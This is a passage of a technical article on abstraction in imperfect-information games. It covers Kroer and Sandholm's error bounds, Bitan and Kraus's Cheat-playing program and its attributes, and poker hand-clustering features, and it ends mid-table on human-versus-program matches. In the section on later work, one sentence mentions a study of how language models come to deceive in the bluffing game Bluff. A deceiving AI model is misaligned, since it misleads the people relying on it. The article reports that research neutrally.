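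Gonzalez's guarantee requires the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. The distances satisfy it when the payoffs are on the same scale. But poker pots vary in size, and multiplying every payoff by five does not change which action is best. Kroer and Sandholm therefore also allow a scaling factor *δ*, which makes the payoff error |*u*(*z*) − *δu*(*z′*)|. States that differ mainly in pot size can then merge with little error, but the triangle inequality fails.

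They give an example with three information states, each with two positions that have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The payoffs are 1 and 2 in the first state, 5 and 11 in the second, and 10 and 23 in the third. Multiplying the first state's payoffs by 5 gives 5 and 10, which is off by 1 from the second. Doubling the second state's payoffs gives 10 and 22, which is off by 1 from the third. But multiplying the first state's payoffs by 10 gives 10 and 20, which is off by 3 from the third. Each error is in the position with probability 0.1, so the direct distance from the first state to the third is 0.3, while the distances through the second state add up to 0.2.

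Finding the best abstraction is hard even in games with one player and a game tree of height two. Kroer and Sandholm prove that, in such games, deciding whether an abstraction of a given size can meet a given bound is NP-complete, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof turns any set of points on a plane into a game. Each point becomes an information state with two positions, and one action's payoff is the point's horizontal coordinate in one position and its vertical coordinate in the other. A second action has payoffs so large that the positions can be matched in only one way when two states are merged. The loss from merging two states is then the larger of the differences between their coordinates, so an algorithm that could find the best abstraction could also solve a clustering problem known to be NP-hard. For that kind of distance, even guaranteeing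 a result less than twice the best possible is NP-hard, so in general no polynomial-time method can improve on Gonzalez's factor of two unless P = NP.

### How useful the bounds are

Kroer and Sandholm tested the bounds on die-roll poker, in which each player rolls a private die in each of two rounds, with betting after each roll, and the higher total wins. After the second roll, a player has seen one of 36 combinations. Kroer and Sandholm used an integer program, an exact but potentially slow method, to find the grouping with the lowest bound for each number of buckets. With one or two buckets, the bound exceeded the largest possible payoff. With eight, it was below the loss from always folding, and with eleven it was zero. Two dice have eleven possible totals and only the total affects the showdown, so merging rolls with the same total is free.

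They also correlated the two players' rolls, using four-sided dice, so that merging introduced probability errors as well. They ran CFR on the merged games and measured how much the two players together could still gain in the full game. In the most strongly correlated version, this fell to about 0.25, compared with 1 for always folding. In the more correlated games, it stopped falling after about a thousand iterations, and the remainder was probably the loss caused by merging. The bounds were between about one and a hundred times the measured figure, so they are most useful for small merges of nearly identical states. A smaller bound also does not guarantee a better strategy, since keeping more distinctions can make the strategy worse, as a later section explains.

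These tests merged states only at the last level. Merging at several levels is harder because the errors at each level add up, and a merge at one level determines which merges the theorem allows at another. In die-roll poker, a player can merge two first rolls only if the second rolls that follow them are also merged in pairs. Gonzalez's factor of two applies to each level separately, not to the whole game.

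Computing the bounds requires the full game's payoffs and chance probabilities, but not its solution. A program has to go through everything that can happen after each of the two states being compared. For two river hands in hold'em, that is 990 opposing hands and one round of betting, but for two starting hands it is almost the whole game.

The most serious limitation is the condition on matching actions, which requires paired endings to follow the same sequence of information states and actions in the small game, for the opponents as well as for the player. Kroer and Sandholm (2018) point out in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* that the best abstraction methods used in practice do not satisfy it. In hold'em, two starting hands can have similar chances of winning, but a flop may improve only one of them, so that they then belong in different buckets.

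The 2018 paper removes the condition and gives an exact breakdown of the loss from merging for a much wider class of abstractions, with any number of players. But the breakdown depends on the strategies the players use, so it can measure an abstraction only after someone has solved it. By then, a program that can search the whole game could also measure exploitability directly by calculating a best response. To bound the loss in advance, Kroer and Sandholm have to bring back a weaker version of the condition, and they give an example of a game in which dropping it altogether allows a large loss that their method cannot detect.

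They also prove the first bounds for approximate equilibria of the abstract game. Earlier results covered exact equilibria, or strategies with low regret at every information state. The abstract version of a large game is usually still too big to solve exactly, so a program can often compute only an approximate equilibrium.

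## How were the attributes chosen by hand for the Cheat Game?

When people abstract a game, there is often no theorem that covers it and no bound tight enough to be useful. They then choose attributes using their knowledge of the game and test the result. Bitan and Kraus did this for Cheat and list every attribute they kept, so we can work out which situations their program could tell apart.

### The rules

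Cheat, also known as Bullshit or I Doubt It, is usually a party game for three or more players. Bitan and Kraus adapted it for two people playing online. Each player starts with eight cards from a standard 52-card deck, and the first to get rid of all their cards wins. On each turn, a player either takes a card from the deck or lays one to four cards face down on a pile and claims that they are all of a certain rank, for example "two eights". The claim may be a lie. The top card of the deck sets the starting rank, and each claim must be exactly one rank above or below the previous one. The ranks form a circle, so an ace follows a king.

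The opponent may respond to a claim by calling cheat, and both players then see the whole pile. The player who made the claim takes the pile if the claim was a lie, and the challenger takes it if the claim was true. If nobody has won after 100 rounds, the player with fewer cards wins.

### What a player can see

Players see their own cards, every claim, and the number of cards in the opponent's hand, the pile and the deck. They do not see the opponent's cards or what the opponent has put on the pile. A challenge reveals the pile, so players can remember which cards the loser picked up.

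There are 752,538,150 possible opening hands. Suits never matter in Cheat, so a player can treat cards of the same rank as interchangeable. This lossless merge leaves 120,055 kinds of opening hand. After seeing their own hand and the first face-up card, a player still faces 145,008,513 possible opposing hands.

The number of information states grows quickly as the game goes on, because each one includes everything the player has seen so far. Bitan and Kraus estimate that the game tree has up to 164¹⁰⁰, or about 10²²², nodes, based on the 164 moves open to a player with eight cards. They grouped the moves into 18 types, but that still left more than 10¹²⁵ possible sequences over 100 rounds, so they also had to merge information states.

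### The sixteen attributes

Two situations fall in the same bucket if they match on all of the following.

| Attributes | What they record | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the opponent's last action: a true claim, a false claim, taking a card, or calling cheat | 4 |
| 2, 3 | whether the player has a card one rank above the last claim, and one rank below | 4 |
| 4, 5, 6 | the number of cards in the player's hand, the opponent's hand and the pile, each capped | 216 |
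| 7 | the round, from 1 to 100 | 100 |
| 8, 9 | an estimate of how many cards the opponent has one rank above the last claim, and one rank below, each capped | 9 |
| 10, 11 | whether the player has already claimed those two ranks since the last challenge | 4 |
| 12, 13 | whether the opponent has already claimed them since the last challenge | 4 |
| 14, 15 | whether the opponent has caught the player lying about those ranks | 4 |
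| 16 | whether the opponent has caught the player lying about any rank | 2 |

The estimates of the opponent's hand come from the cards the opponent picked up after earlier challenges. Past claims matter because the deck has only four cards of each rank, so a player who keeps claiming eights becomes less believable.

Two capping functions shorten the counts. For the hands and the pile,

*ψ*(*x*) = *x* if *x* ≤ 4, 5 if 5 ≤ *x* ≤ 8, and 6 if *x* > 8.

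Hands of five and eight cards therefore look the same, as do hands of nine and thirty. A player can lay at most four cards in a turn, so the cut-offs fit the rules quite well, because the exact counts cover the hands a player could empty in one move. For the estimates of the opponent's cards, *φ*(*x*) = *x* if *x* ≤ 2, and 3 otherwise.

Multiplying the last column gives 398,131,200 combinations. That is just over half the number of opening hands, and these combinations have to cover the whole game. The true number of buckets is somewhat different. Three eighths of the combinations cannot occur, because anyone caught lying about one of the two neighbouring ranks has also been caught lying about at least one rank. But the listed values start at one, although the pile, the opponent's hand and the estimates can all be zero. Counting those zeros would more than double the total.

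Including the round number greatly increases the number of combinations, which would otherwise be only about 4 million. The round matters towards the end, when the 100-round limit decides the winner, but a player probably doesn't need to tell round 12 from round 13. Grouping the rounds into four bands would have left room for four more yes-or-no attributes about the player's cards.

### How the program uses the buckets

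The poker programs in earlier sections solved the small game in advance. Bitan and Kraus's program instead chooses each move during play by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many games from the current position and records how well each move turned out. Later simulations favour moves that have done well but sometimes try others. When a simulation reaches a bucket with no record, it plays to the end by a fixed rule, the rollout policy. Bitan and Kraus used a version of the tree search called Smooth-UCT, which sometimes plays the average of its past choices.

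All information states in a bucket share one record. The program had 25 seconds per move, the average time people took when playing one another. In that time, it would rarely reach exactly the same information state twice beyond the first few turns, so a separate record for each state would contain too few results to be of much use.

Looking up records also takes time, so Bitan and Kraus packed the sixteen attributes into a single 32-bit number, which takes 4 bytes instead of the 15 that straightforward storage needs. The number uses seven bits for the round, three for each hand and for the pile, two for each estimate of the opponent's cards, and so on, leaving one bit unused. The packing merges no further states, and it let the program run twelve times as many simulations in the same time.

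The opponent's last action needs special treatment, because a player cannot see whether a claim was true. After a claim, the program searches both possibilities, once as though the claim were true and once as though it were false. It then calculates the expected payoff of each reply *a* as

*P*(true) *Q*(true, *a*) + *P*(false) *Q*(false, *a*),

where *Q* is the average result from the simulations and *P* is an estimate of how likely each case is. For example, suppose calling cheat is worth 0.6 if the claim was a lie and −0.8 if it was true, and playing on is worth 0 either way. If the two cases are equally likely, calling cheat averages −0.1, so the program plays on. If a lie has a probability of 70%, calling cheat averages 0.18, and the program should challenge.

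In the simulations, all claims are public, so the simulated opponent knows when the player is lying. The search should therefore underrate lies, a side effect that Bitan and Kraus do not discuss. They report how often people lied to the program, but not how often the program lied to people.

### What the attributes leave out

Only three of the sixteen attributes depend directly on the player's own cards: the number of cards in the hand, whether it includes the rank above the last claim, and whether it includes the rank below. Everyone starts with eight cards, so these attributes sort all opening hands into four groups. If the first face-up card is a seven, about 24% of hands contain both an eight and a six, 27% an eight but no six, 27% a six but no eight, and 23% neither. The program does not record the other cards or whether a player has one eight or four.

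Some of the omissions lose nothing. Because the ranks form a circle, moving every card and claim up by the same number of ranks gives an equivalent game, so the program needs to store only each card's position relative to the last claim. Swapping "above" and "below" throughout also gives an equivalent game, so Bitan and Kraus could have merged mirror-image situations without changing the value of the game. But people do not treat the two directions alike. In the human games they used to build the rollout policy, 54% of moves were claims of the higher rank and only 32% were claims of the lower one.

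Other omissions do matter. Suppose the last claim was a seven, and the player has two cards, an eight and either a ten or a king. All sixteen attributes are the same in both cases. The player can lay the eight honestly, or lay the other card and call it an eight.

The lie works equally well with either card. If the opponent does not challenge it and claims a seven or a nine, the player can lay the eight honestly on the next turn and win. If the player lays the eight honestly first, a ten can still win on the next turn if the opponent claims a nine, but the player cannot lay a king honestly whatever the opponent claims. Lying about a last card does not work, because an opponent who does not challenge it loses the game.

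For example, suppose the opponent challenges 40% of the time and otherwise claims a seven or a nine equally often. Suppose also that a player caught lying always loses, and that a player left with one card they cannot lay honestly wins half the time, even when the opponent has just picked up the pile after a mistaken challenge. The player's chances of winning are as follows.

| | Lie | Honest eight |
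|---|---|---|
| eight and ten | 60% | 65% |
| eight and king | 60% | 50% |

The player should be honest with the ten and lie with the king. If the two hands are equally likely, that wins 62.5% of the time. A player who has merged the two hands does best by always lying, which wins 60% of the time.

The program may avoid part of this loss. As Bitan and Kraus describe the search, each simulation starts from a position that fits everything the player knows, including their actual cards, so the program can tell the ten from the king when choosing its current move. But it still plays the two hands alike on later turns of the simulation, which distorts its estimates of the current move's value.

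The buckets also group together hands with different legal moves. In the position above, a player with two eights can lay both honestly and win at once, but a player with an eight and a king cannot. The formal definition of an abstraction forbids such groupings, though a search program can handle them by considering only the moves that the actual cards allow.

The rollout policy uses some information that the sixteen attributes leave out, such as the player's cards of the claimed rank and the opponent's past lies. The policy includes special rules for challenging a lie, which Bitan and Kraus based on an experienced player's advice. Under these rules, a simulated player challenges if the opponent has run out of cards, if the pile has more than eight cards, or if the player has a card of the claimed rank. The rules also take into account the opponent's record, for instance whether the player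 has caught them lying about the same rank before.

### How Bitan and Kraus chose the attributes

An experienced player picked several subsets of attributes, and Bitan and Kraus tested these extensively against people and kept the one that performed best. They do not report how many subsets they tried, which attributes the losing subsets contained, how many games they used to test each one, or any of the scores. Without the scores, we cannot tell how much better the chosen subset was than the next best.

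The gap is noticeable because the paper describes other parts of the program in much more detail. For three of the search's numerical settings, it gives the ranges of values tried and describes a tournament between copies of the program, with 100 matches per pairing. A similar tournament could have compared attribute subsets with little effort, though it would have measured success against programs instead of people.

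Testing against people limits how many subsets anyone can compare. Even if the expert had considered only the attributes in the final list, and had kept or dropped each above-and-below pair together, there would have been 2,048 possible subsets. Telling two good subsets apart also takes many matches: about 900 per program, by the usual statistical standards, to distinguish one that wins 80% of its matches from one that wins 85%. With fewer matches, the best performer among several close candidates may just have been lucky.

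The best subset also depends on the time available. With finer attributes, each bucket receives fewer simulations, so a subset that wins at 25 seconds per move might lose to a more detailed one on a faster computer. Bitan and Kraus tested on a standard PC.

*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) describes a chicken-and-egg problem with abstraction. Choosing a good abstraction requires knowing the game's equilibrium, which is what the abstraction is meant to find. Automatic methods face this problem too, as a later section explains, but an expert can at least draw on experience of good play.

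### The test against 120 people

Bitan and Kraus recruited 120 people in the United States, aged 20 to 50, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read the instructions and took a quiz on the rules, then played three to five matches. They earned a payment for each match and a bonus for each win. Bitan and Kraus randomly assigned each participant to one of three programs, which differed only in how they estimated whether the opponent had lied.

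- MGA always treated a true claim and a lie as equally likely. As described, it did so even when its own cards proved that the claim was a lie.
- PMGA used a model that predicted lies from the opponent's behaviour.
- FPMGA looked at the cards the opponent had actually laid, but Bitan and Kraus limited it to being right 85% of the time, as a stand-in for a better model. They compensated its opponents for the unfair advantage.

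The prediction model was trained on 1,275 true claims and 1,157 lies from games between 60 other people. It used 21 features, such as how long the opponent took to respond and the share of their lies that had been caught. The best version correctly classified about three quarters of the true claims and about three quarters of the lies. It rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random true claim about 82% of the time.

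Bitan and Kraus report a win ratio of 88.97% for their method but don't say which of the three programs achieved it. It was probably not MGA, because people won 13% of their first two matches against MGA and 28% of their last two. Both programs with predictions won significantly more matches than MGA, and FPMGA won significantly more than PMGA. The programs also differed in the average number of cards they held relative to their human opponents. A negative number means that the program held fewer cards.

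| Program | Estimate of whether the opponent lied | Average card difference |
|---|---|---|
| MGA | always 50% | −2.89 |
| PMGA | prediction model | −3.51 |
| FPMGA | correct 85% of the time | −4.56 |

A difference this large between the three would arise by chance about twice in a thousand experiments (*p* = .002).

The experiment shows that predicting lies helps, and that better predictions help more. It cannot show whether the sixteen attributes were a good choice, because all three programs used the same ones. The win ratio shows that a program with these attributes can beat most people who sign up online. But some participants may have been new to the game, and a program can beat beginners even if it merges many situations that a strong player would treat differently.

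The matches were also short, and three to five of them gave opponents little time to notice a merge's effects and then exploit it. People did better against MGA in later matches, but about the same against the other two programs. They may have been learning MGA's habits, or just learning the game. People also lied slightly less often to the programs that predicted lies (40.4% of claims against FPMGA and 42.4% against PMGA) than to MGA (44.8%). Bitan and Kraus note that these differences in behaviour were not statistically significant.

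### Later work

Bitan and Kraus published a three-page version of the study in 2018. They repeat the experiment and results but leave out the list of attributes, and say only that they selected attributes by importance. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the full 2017 paper and the short version on its *Moshe Bitan* page, last updated in April 2024, but no journal article and no follow-up on Cheat. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of different attributes for the game.

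Later research on bluffing games has mostly studied the lies themselves. In *An agent for competing with humans in a deceptive game*, Mansbach, Neiterman and Azaria (2021) trained a model to detect lies from a speaker's voice in English and Hebrew. A program using the model beat people significantly more often than a simple program without it did. This result supports predicting lies but gives no evidence about which attributes to choose.

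Researchers can now have a language model play such a game without listing any attributes. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses a two-player game called Bluff to study how language models come to deceive. The model receives a written description of its whole hand, the recent turns, the size of the pile and the number of cards its opponent has. The description omits older turns, but the model has to work out which of the details it does include matter.

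## Which features of a hand have poker programs kept?

Like Bitan and Kraus, poker researchers did not know in advance which hands a good player would treat alike. But they could calculate a hand's exact chance of winning, and they could compare two sets of attributes by having programs that used them play each other for millions of hands. Between about 2000 and 2014, they moved from having experts group the hands to using clustering algorithms. Most of the new features corrected a fault in the earlier ones.

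### Groups chosen by hand

*Towards Approximately Optimal Poker* is an early example. For games with a single betting round, it ranks every possible hand by strength and divides the ranking into bins. It also bins cards still to come, so the next public card might be recorded only as "a low diamond". Even very few bins worked quite well. Shi and Littman (2001), in *Abstraction Methods for Game Theoretic Poker*, worked on Rhode Island hold'em, the simplified game that GameShrink later solved exactly.

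In 2003, Billings, Burch and colleagues did the same for the full game of two-player limit hold'em in *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*. They argue that a bucket should ideally contain hands that a player bets the same way throughout a round. They count 17 betting sequences per round that occur in practice, so 17 buckets would be enough if players never chose actions at random. Their computers could handle only six or seven buckets per player in each round, which already makes 36 or 49 pairs.

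The main feature poker programs kept was the chance of winning if the remaining cards came at random and the opponent was equally likely to hold any hand. The programs used smaller buckets for the strongest hands, because a player has to distinguish among the few hands that are worth raising.

Billings and colleagues reserved one bucket for hands that are weak now but could become very strong, such as four cards of the same suit with more cards to come. A bet with such a hand is a semi-bluff, because the opponent may fold and, if not, the hand may still improve. They compared six strength buckets with five strength buckets plus this special one. In the second version, most bluffs came from the special bucket, and the program sometimes played it just like the strongest bucket. They concluded that the special bucket improved the program's choice of bluffing hands, but gave no figure for the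 gain.

### Average strength

To sort hands without an expert, a program needs a number for each one. On the river, a hand's strength (HS) is the probability that it beats a random opposing hand, with a tie usually counted as half a win. Before the river, expected hand strength (E[HS]) is the average HS over all possible remaining public cards. Before the flop, it is 0.852 for a pair of aces and 0.824 for a pair of kings (Moravčík, 2014, *Evaluating public state space abstractions in extensive form games*).

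The simplest automatic method is percentile bucketing, which ranks hands by a measure such as E[HS] and divides them into groups of equal size, as Zinkevich and colleagues did for the first CFR program. Equal groups are coarse for the strongest hands, which Billings and colleagues had put in smaller groups. With ten buckets before the flop, the six ways to hold two aces share a bucket with more than 120 weaker hands.

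Another method is to merge hands whose values differ by less than some threshold. Gilpin and Sandholm adapted GameShrink to do this, but their later paper *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games* (2007) describes three faults in the method. The worst is that merges form chains. If the threshold is 0.05, hands with strengths of 0.50, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.62 can all end up in one bucket, although the first and last differ by 0.12. A designer also cannot set the number of buckets directly, and has to adjust the threshold and run the program again. Each run took more than a month on a version of hold'em with three betting rounds.

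Gilpin and Sandholm switched to k-means clustering, which sorts hands into a chosen number of groups, *k*. The program places *k* centres at arbitrary values, assigns each hand to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average value of its hands. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The result depends on the starting centres, so they ran the program several times and kept the best grouping.

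They could afford 15 buckets before the flop and 225 on the flop. Giving each starting bucket 15 flop buckets would waste some, because hands in some starting buckets vary more after the flop than hands in others. For every starting bucket *i*, they therefore ran k-means with each possible number of flop buckets from 1 to 30 and recorded the error *c*ᵢ(*k*), which measures how far hands lie from their centres. An integer program then chose the numbers *k*ᵢ to minimize

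Σ *p*ᵢ *c*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ), subject to Σ *k*ᵢ ≤ 225,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of being dealt a hand in bucket *i*. They shared out 900 buckets on the turn in the same way.

### What an average hides

Even a perfect clustering by E[HS] merges hands that players should treat differently. The table shows three imaginary hands whose strength on the river can take only five values, with the probability of each value.

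| Strength on the river | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | E[HS] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steady hand | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| drawing hand | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| stronger steady hand | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The steady hand and the drawing hand have the same average strength, so any method based on expected hand strength (E[HS]) puts them in the same bucket. But the drawing hand will end up either very strong or very weak, and the player holding it will know which before the last round of betting.

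Hands with nearly the same average strength can have very different distributions of final strength. Johanson and colleagues compare a pair of fours, whose average hand strength (E[HS]) is 0.570, with jack-ten suited, at 0.575, and a pair of sixes, at 0.633, with king-queen suited, at 0.634. The pairs usually finish with a strength near their average, but the suited hands almost never do, because the public cards either help them a great deal or leave them weak.

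The first fix was expected hand strength squared, or E[HS²], which averages the square of the final strength. It equals the square of the average strength plus the variance, so if two hands have the same average, the less certain one scores higher. In the example, the steady hand scores 0.266 and the drawing hand 0.41. But a hand certain to finish with a strength of 0.64 also scores 0.41, so the measure groups it with the drawing hand even though the two are unlike.

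Nested bucketing uses both measures. A program might sort hands into five equal groups by E[HS²] and then split each group in two by E[HS], which makes ten buckets. Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's program, used this method in the Annual Computer Poker Competition from 2007 to 2009.

Gilpin and colleagues gave two reasons why an average and a variance are still not enough. Distributions of different shapes can have the same average and variance, and neither number shows when the player will find out how good the hand is. Suppose two hands are each equally likely to end as a certain win or a certain loss, but the turn card settles one and the river card settles the other. The player waiting for the turn card can fold a losing hand before the betting on the turn, when the bets double. The player waiting for the river card has to pay for that round or give up a hand that might have won.

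### Looking ahead to the next round

Gilpin and colleagues therefore described each hand by the situations it might lead to, a method they called potential-aware abstraction. There are far too many later situations to list the probability of each one. Two different hands also never lead to exactly the same situation, so such lists would make all hands look equally different. The researchers instead grouped the later situations first and worked backwards, sorting the starting hands in four steps.

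1. On the river, sort all 2,809,475,760 combinations of private and public cards into 5 groups by the chance of winning.
2. On the turn, go through the possible river cards for each of the 305,377,800 combinations and record what share leads to each of the 5 groups. These five shares form a histogram. Sort the histograms into 10 groups with k-means.
3. On the flop, record for each combination what share of turn cards leads to each of the 10 groups, and sort these histograms into 20 groups.
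4. Before the flop, do the same for the starting hands with the 20 flop groups, and sort them into the final 20 buckets.

For example, suppose a player has four spades after the turn and nothing else of value. Nine of the 46 unseen cards are spades. If each spade puts the hand in the strongest of five river groups and every other card puts it in the weakest, the histogram is about (0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0.2). A poor but steady hand might have (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0, 0). If the groups have average strengths of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, both hands average about 0.26, but their histograms differ greatly.

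The distance between two histograms was the L2 (straight-line) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each position.

For the flop and the turn, Gilpin and colleagues repeated the backward pass on the hands in each bucket of the previous round, because the distinctions that matter on the flop are different for two aces than for a seven and a two. An integer program again allocated the buckets, giving each of the 20 starting buckets between 18 and 51 flop buckets. No cards are dealt after the river, so there they clustered hands by their chance of winning plus half their chance of tying.

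The resulting program, GS3, beat its predecessor, GS2, by about 222 mbb/g over 25,000 hands. GS2 had clustered hands by average strength. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the new features, because GS3 also had many more buckets and solved all four rounds together, whereas GS2 had solved the early and late rounds separately.

### Earth mover's distance

L2 distance does not account for how far apart the groups in a histogram are. Suppose one hand is certain to end in the weakest of five groups, a second in the next weakest, and a third in the strongest. The L2 distance between any two of these hands is √2, even though the first two are nearly alike.

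Earth mover's distance corrects this. If each histogram is a row of earth piles, the distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. For the three hands above, the distance is 1 between the first and second, 3 between the second and third, and 4 between the first and third.

Moravčík explains that a program can find the distance in one pass when the piles are evenly spaced on a line. It starts at the left and keeps a running total of the earth to carry to the next position. At each position, it adds the first histogram's pile to the total and subtracts the second's. A negative total means earth has to move left. The distance is the sum of the totals with their signs ignored. The calculation for the steady and drawing hands from the earlier table is as follows.

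| Strength on the river | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steady hand | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| drawing hand | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| running total | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The distance between the steady hand and the drawing hand is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.6 steps. The distance between the steady hand and the stronger steady hand is 1, because every pile moves one step to the right. A program that uses this distance and has to merge two of the three hands will therefore group the two steady hands, whereas a program that uses E[HS] would group the steady hand with the drawing hand.

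Johanson and colleagues found the same pattern in the real hands. The earth mover's distance is 3.101 between the pair of fours and the pair of sixes, and 3.103 between jack-ten suited and king-queen suited. It is 5.286 between the sixes and king-queen suited, which have nearly the same E[HS]. Sorting the four hands into two buckets by this distance puts the pairs in one and the suited hands in the other.

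This method compares distributions of strength on the river, so it still doesn't capture when a player will learn the outcome. For the example hands that depend on the turn card and the river card, the distributions are identical, so the distance between them is zero. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2014), in *Potential-Aware Imperfect-Recall Abstraction with Earth Mover's Distance in Imperfect-Information Games*, combined earth mover's distance with the backward pass of Gilpin and colleagues. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The program first clusters river hands by their chance of winning plus half their chance of tying. Then, for each earlier round, it builds a histogram of each hand's possible buckets in the next round and clusters the histograms by earth mover's distance.

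On the turn, the histogram covers river buckets, which are ordered by strength. On the flop, it covers turn buckets, which have no natural order because a drawing hand is neither clearly above nor clearly below a steady one. The program then needs a distance between every pair of turn buckets, and it can use the earth mover's distance between their typical histograms. The one-pass sum no longer works, and finding the exact distance means solving a transport problem, like finding the cheapest way to ship goods from warehouses to shops.

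Ganzfried and Sandholm's method outperformed the previous best in no-limit hold'em, though Moravčík describes the improvement as slight. Sandholm called it the leading practical algorithm in 2015. Fu and colleagues still call it the state of the art and list it as a component of the programs that later beat professional players.

### Strength against different opponents

Comparing distributions of hand strength doesn't help on the river. No cards are left to come, so each distribution is a single value, and the earth mover's distance between two hands is the difference between their values. Hold'em has 2,428,287,420 river hands after merging those that differ only by swapping suits, but Fu and colleagues count only 20,687 combinations of chances to win, tie and lose. A program that sorts river hands by these chances alone, without using information from earlier rounds, cannot use more than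 20,687 buckets.

Leduc hold'em, which has two jacks, two queens and two kings, shows what such a program misses. If a player has a queen and the public card is a king, the queen beats the two jacks, ties with the other queen, and loses to the other king. If the player has a king and the public card is a jack, the king beats the two queens, ties with the other king, and loses to the other jack. The chances of winning, tying and losing are the same in both cases if the opponent is equally likely to have any of the four remaining cards. But an opponent who bet before the public card appeared is more likely to have a king than a jack, so the player with the queen is more likely to be losing.

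Hand strength misses this because it treats every opposing hand as equally likely. Johanson and colleagues therefore clustered the 169 kinds of starting hand into eight groups by earth mover's distance, and calculated each hand's chance of winning against a random member of each group. They call the eight resulting numbers opponent cluster hand strength, and compare two hands by the L2 distance between their sets of numbers. The table gives four of the eight numbers for a pair of sixes and for king-queen suited.

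| Opposing group | Examples | Pair of sixes | King-queen suited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | seven-two, eight-three | 0.799 | 0.646 |
| 5 | queen-jack, jack-nine | 0.498 | 0.682 |
| 6 | ace-two, pair of fours | 0.639 | 0.549 |
| 8 | pair of eights or better | 0.183 | 0.389 |

The overall averages are almost equal, but the sixes do better against the weak cards of group 1, and king-queen does better against the high pairs of group 8. The difference matters once an opponent has raised, because a raise makes a weak hand like seven-two unlikely. By this measure, as by earth mover's distance, the sixes are closer to the fours (0.066) than to king-queen (0.105).

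### Which features work best

Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) compared the two approaches in *Expectation-Based Versus Potential-Aware Automated Abstraction in Imperfect Information Games*. Features based on averages gave stronger strategies when there were few buckets, but potential-aware features overtook them as the number of buckets grew.

Johanson and colleagues repeated the comparison in limit hold'em with a more reliable test. They used CFR-BR, a variant of CFR, to look for the least exploitable strategy that each abstraction allows. The table gives that strategy's exploitability in mbb/g, averaged over the seats, for abstractions in which every bucket splits into ten in the next round. "Percentile" means nested percentile buckets of E[HS²] and E[HS] in the first three rounds, and equal groups by hand strength on the river.

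| Feature in the first three rounds | Percentile on the river | Opponent groups on the river |
|---|---|---|
| percentile | 89.6 | 90.4 |
| earth mover's distance | 90.7 | 84.0 |
| opponent groups | 105.4 | 105.5 |

With so few buckets, the elaborate features gain little. Earth mover's distance in the early rounds helps only in combination with opponent groups on the river, and opponent groups in the early rounds make the strategy worse. The gap is much larger when the player forgets earlier buckets, which leaves room for 9,000 buckets in each round after the first in a game of almost the same size. Percentile buckets then give an exploitability of 94.8, and earth mover's distance with opponent groups on the river gives 64.8. (CFR-BR comes with no guarantee of finding the best strategy for a player who forgets, so the true minimum could be lower in both cases.)

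In matches between ordinary CFR strategies over ten million hands, the combination of earth mover's distance and opponent groups also beat percentile buckets, by 2.7 mbb/g with ten buckets and by 18.9 mbb/g with 9,000.

A likely explanation is that if a program with ten buckets uses some to separate drawing hands from steady ones, it has too few left to distinguish strong hands from middling ones well. A program with 9,000 buckets can do both. Billings and colleagues' special bucket is a partial counterexample, because they thought it was worth using one of only six buckets this way. But they judged it by which hands the program chose for bluffing and did not measure exploitability.

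### What people still decide

Clustering removes the need for an expert to assign hands to buckets, but designers still choose what to measure. Almost all the features above start from the chance of winning if nobody folds. They describe how the cards may fall but not how the players will bet, although merging two hands does harm only when their best bets differ. Johanson and colleagues call their use of eight groups of opposing hands an engineering decision to save memory, and say that other choices may work better.

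Designers also set the number of buckets in each round. Gilpin and colleagues chose 20, 800, 4,800 and 28,800, so that each bucket splits into 40 on the flop, 6 on the turn and 6 on the river. They reasoned that the flop, with three new cards, should add at least as many distinctions as the turn and river together, and 40 is slightly more than 6 × 6. Moravčík's program Nyx, which entered the 2013 competition in no-limit hold'em, used 169 buckets before the flop and 1,000 in each later round. He kept the number low so that the program could handle more bet sizes.

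Poker programs also continued to use expert groupings for the public cards. A player whose buckets depend only on the strength of their own hand may be unable to tell a flop of three spades from one of three different suits. If flops that differ only by swapping suits count as one, there are only 1,755, few enough for a person to sort. According to Moravčík, most of the strongest programs of the time used groupings made by expert players, but he objected that these take a lot of work to resize and do not carry over to other games.

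Moravčík's replacement treats each flop as the set of 1,176 hands a player could hold on it. The distance between two flops is the least work needed to match the hands on one with the hands on the other, and an algorithm related to k-means then clusters the flops. He reports a significant improvement over the older abstraction. Comparing flops this way requires a distance between individual hands, and he found that the choice of that distance greatly affected the result. One of the two he considered was the earth mover's distance between the hands' distributions of final strength.

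## What do matches against people show about an abstraction?

Most of the evidence on poker features comes from programs playing one another, and those programs rarely change how they play. Human professionals look for a weakness and keep attacking it once they find one. Testing a program against them is especially useful in no-limit hold'em, which is too large for anyone to calculate exactly how much a strategy could lose. But a match tests the whole program at once, including its buckets, its bet sizes and how long its solver ran, and the result also depends on the opponents and on luck.

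Five matches of two-player hold'em between programs and professionals have become landmarks. The 95% margins below follow from typical standard deviations for the limit matches and from the organisers' reported significance levels for the no-limit matches.

| Program | Game | Opponents | Hands | Program's result (mbb/g) | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti1, 2003 | limit | one expert | 7,030 | −48 | ±140 |
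| Polaris, 2007 | limit | two professionals | 3,990 | −10 | ±80 |
| Polaris, 2008 | limit | seven specialists | 6,000 | +33 | ±65 |
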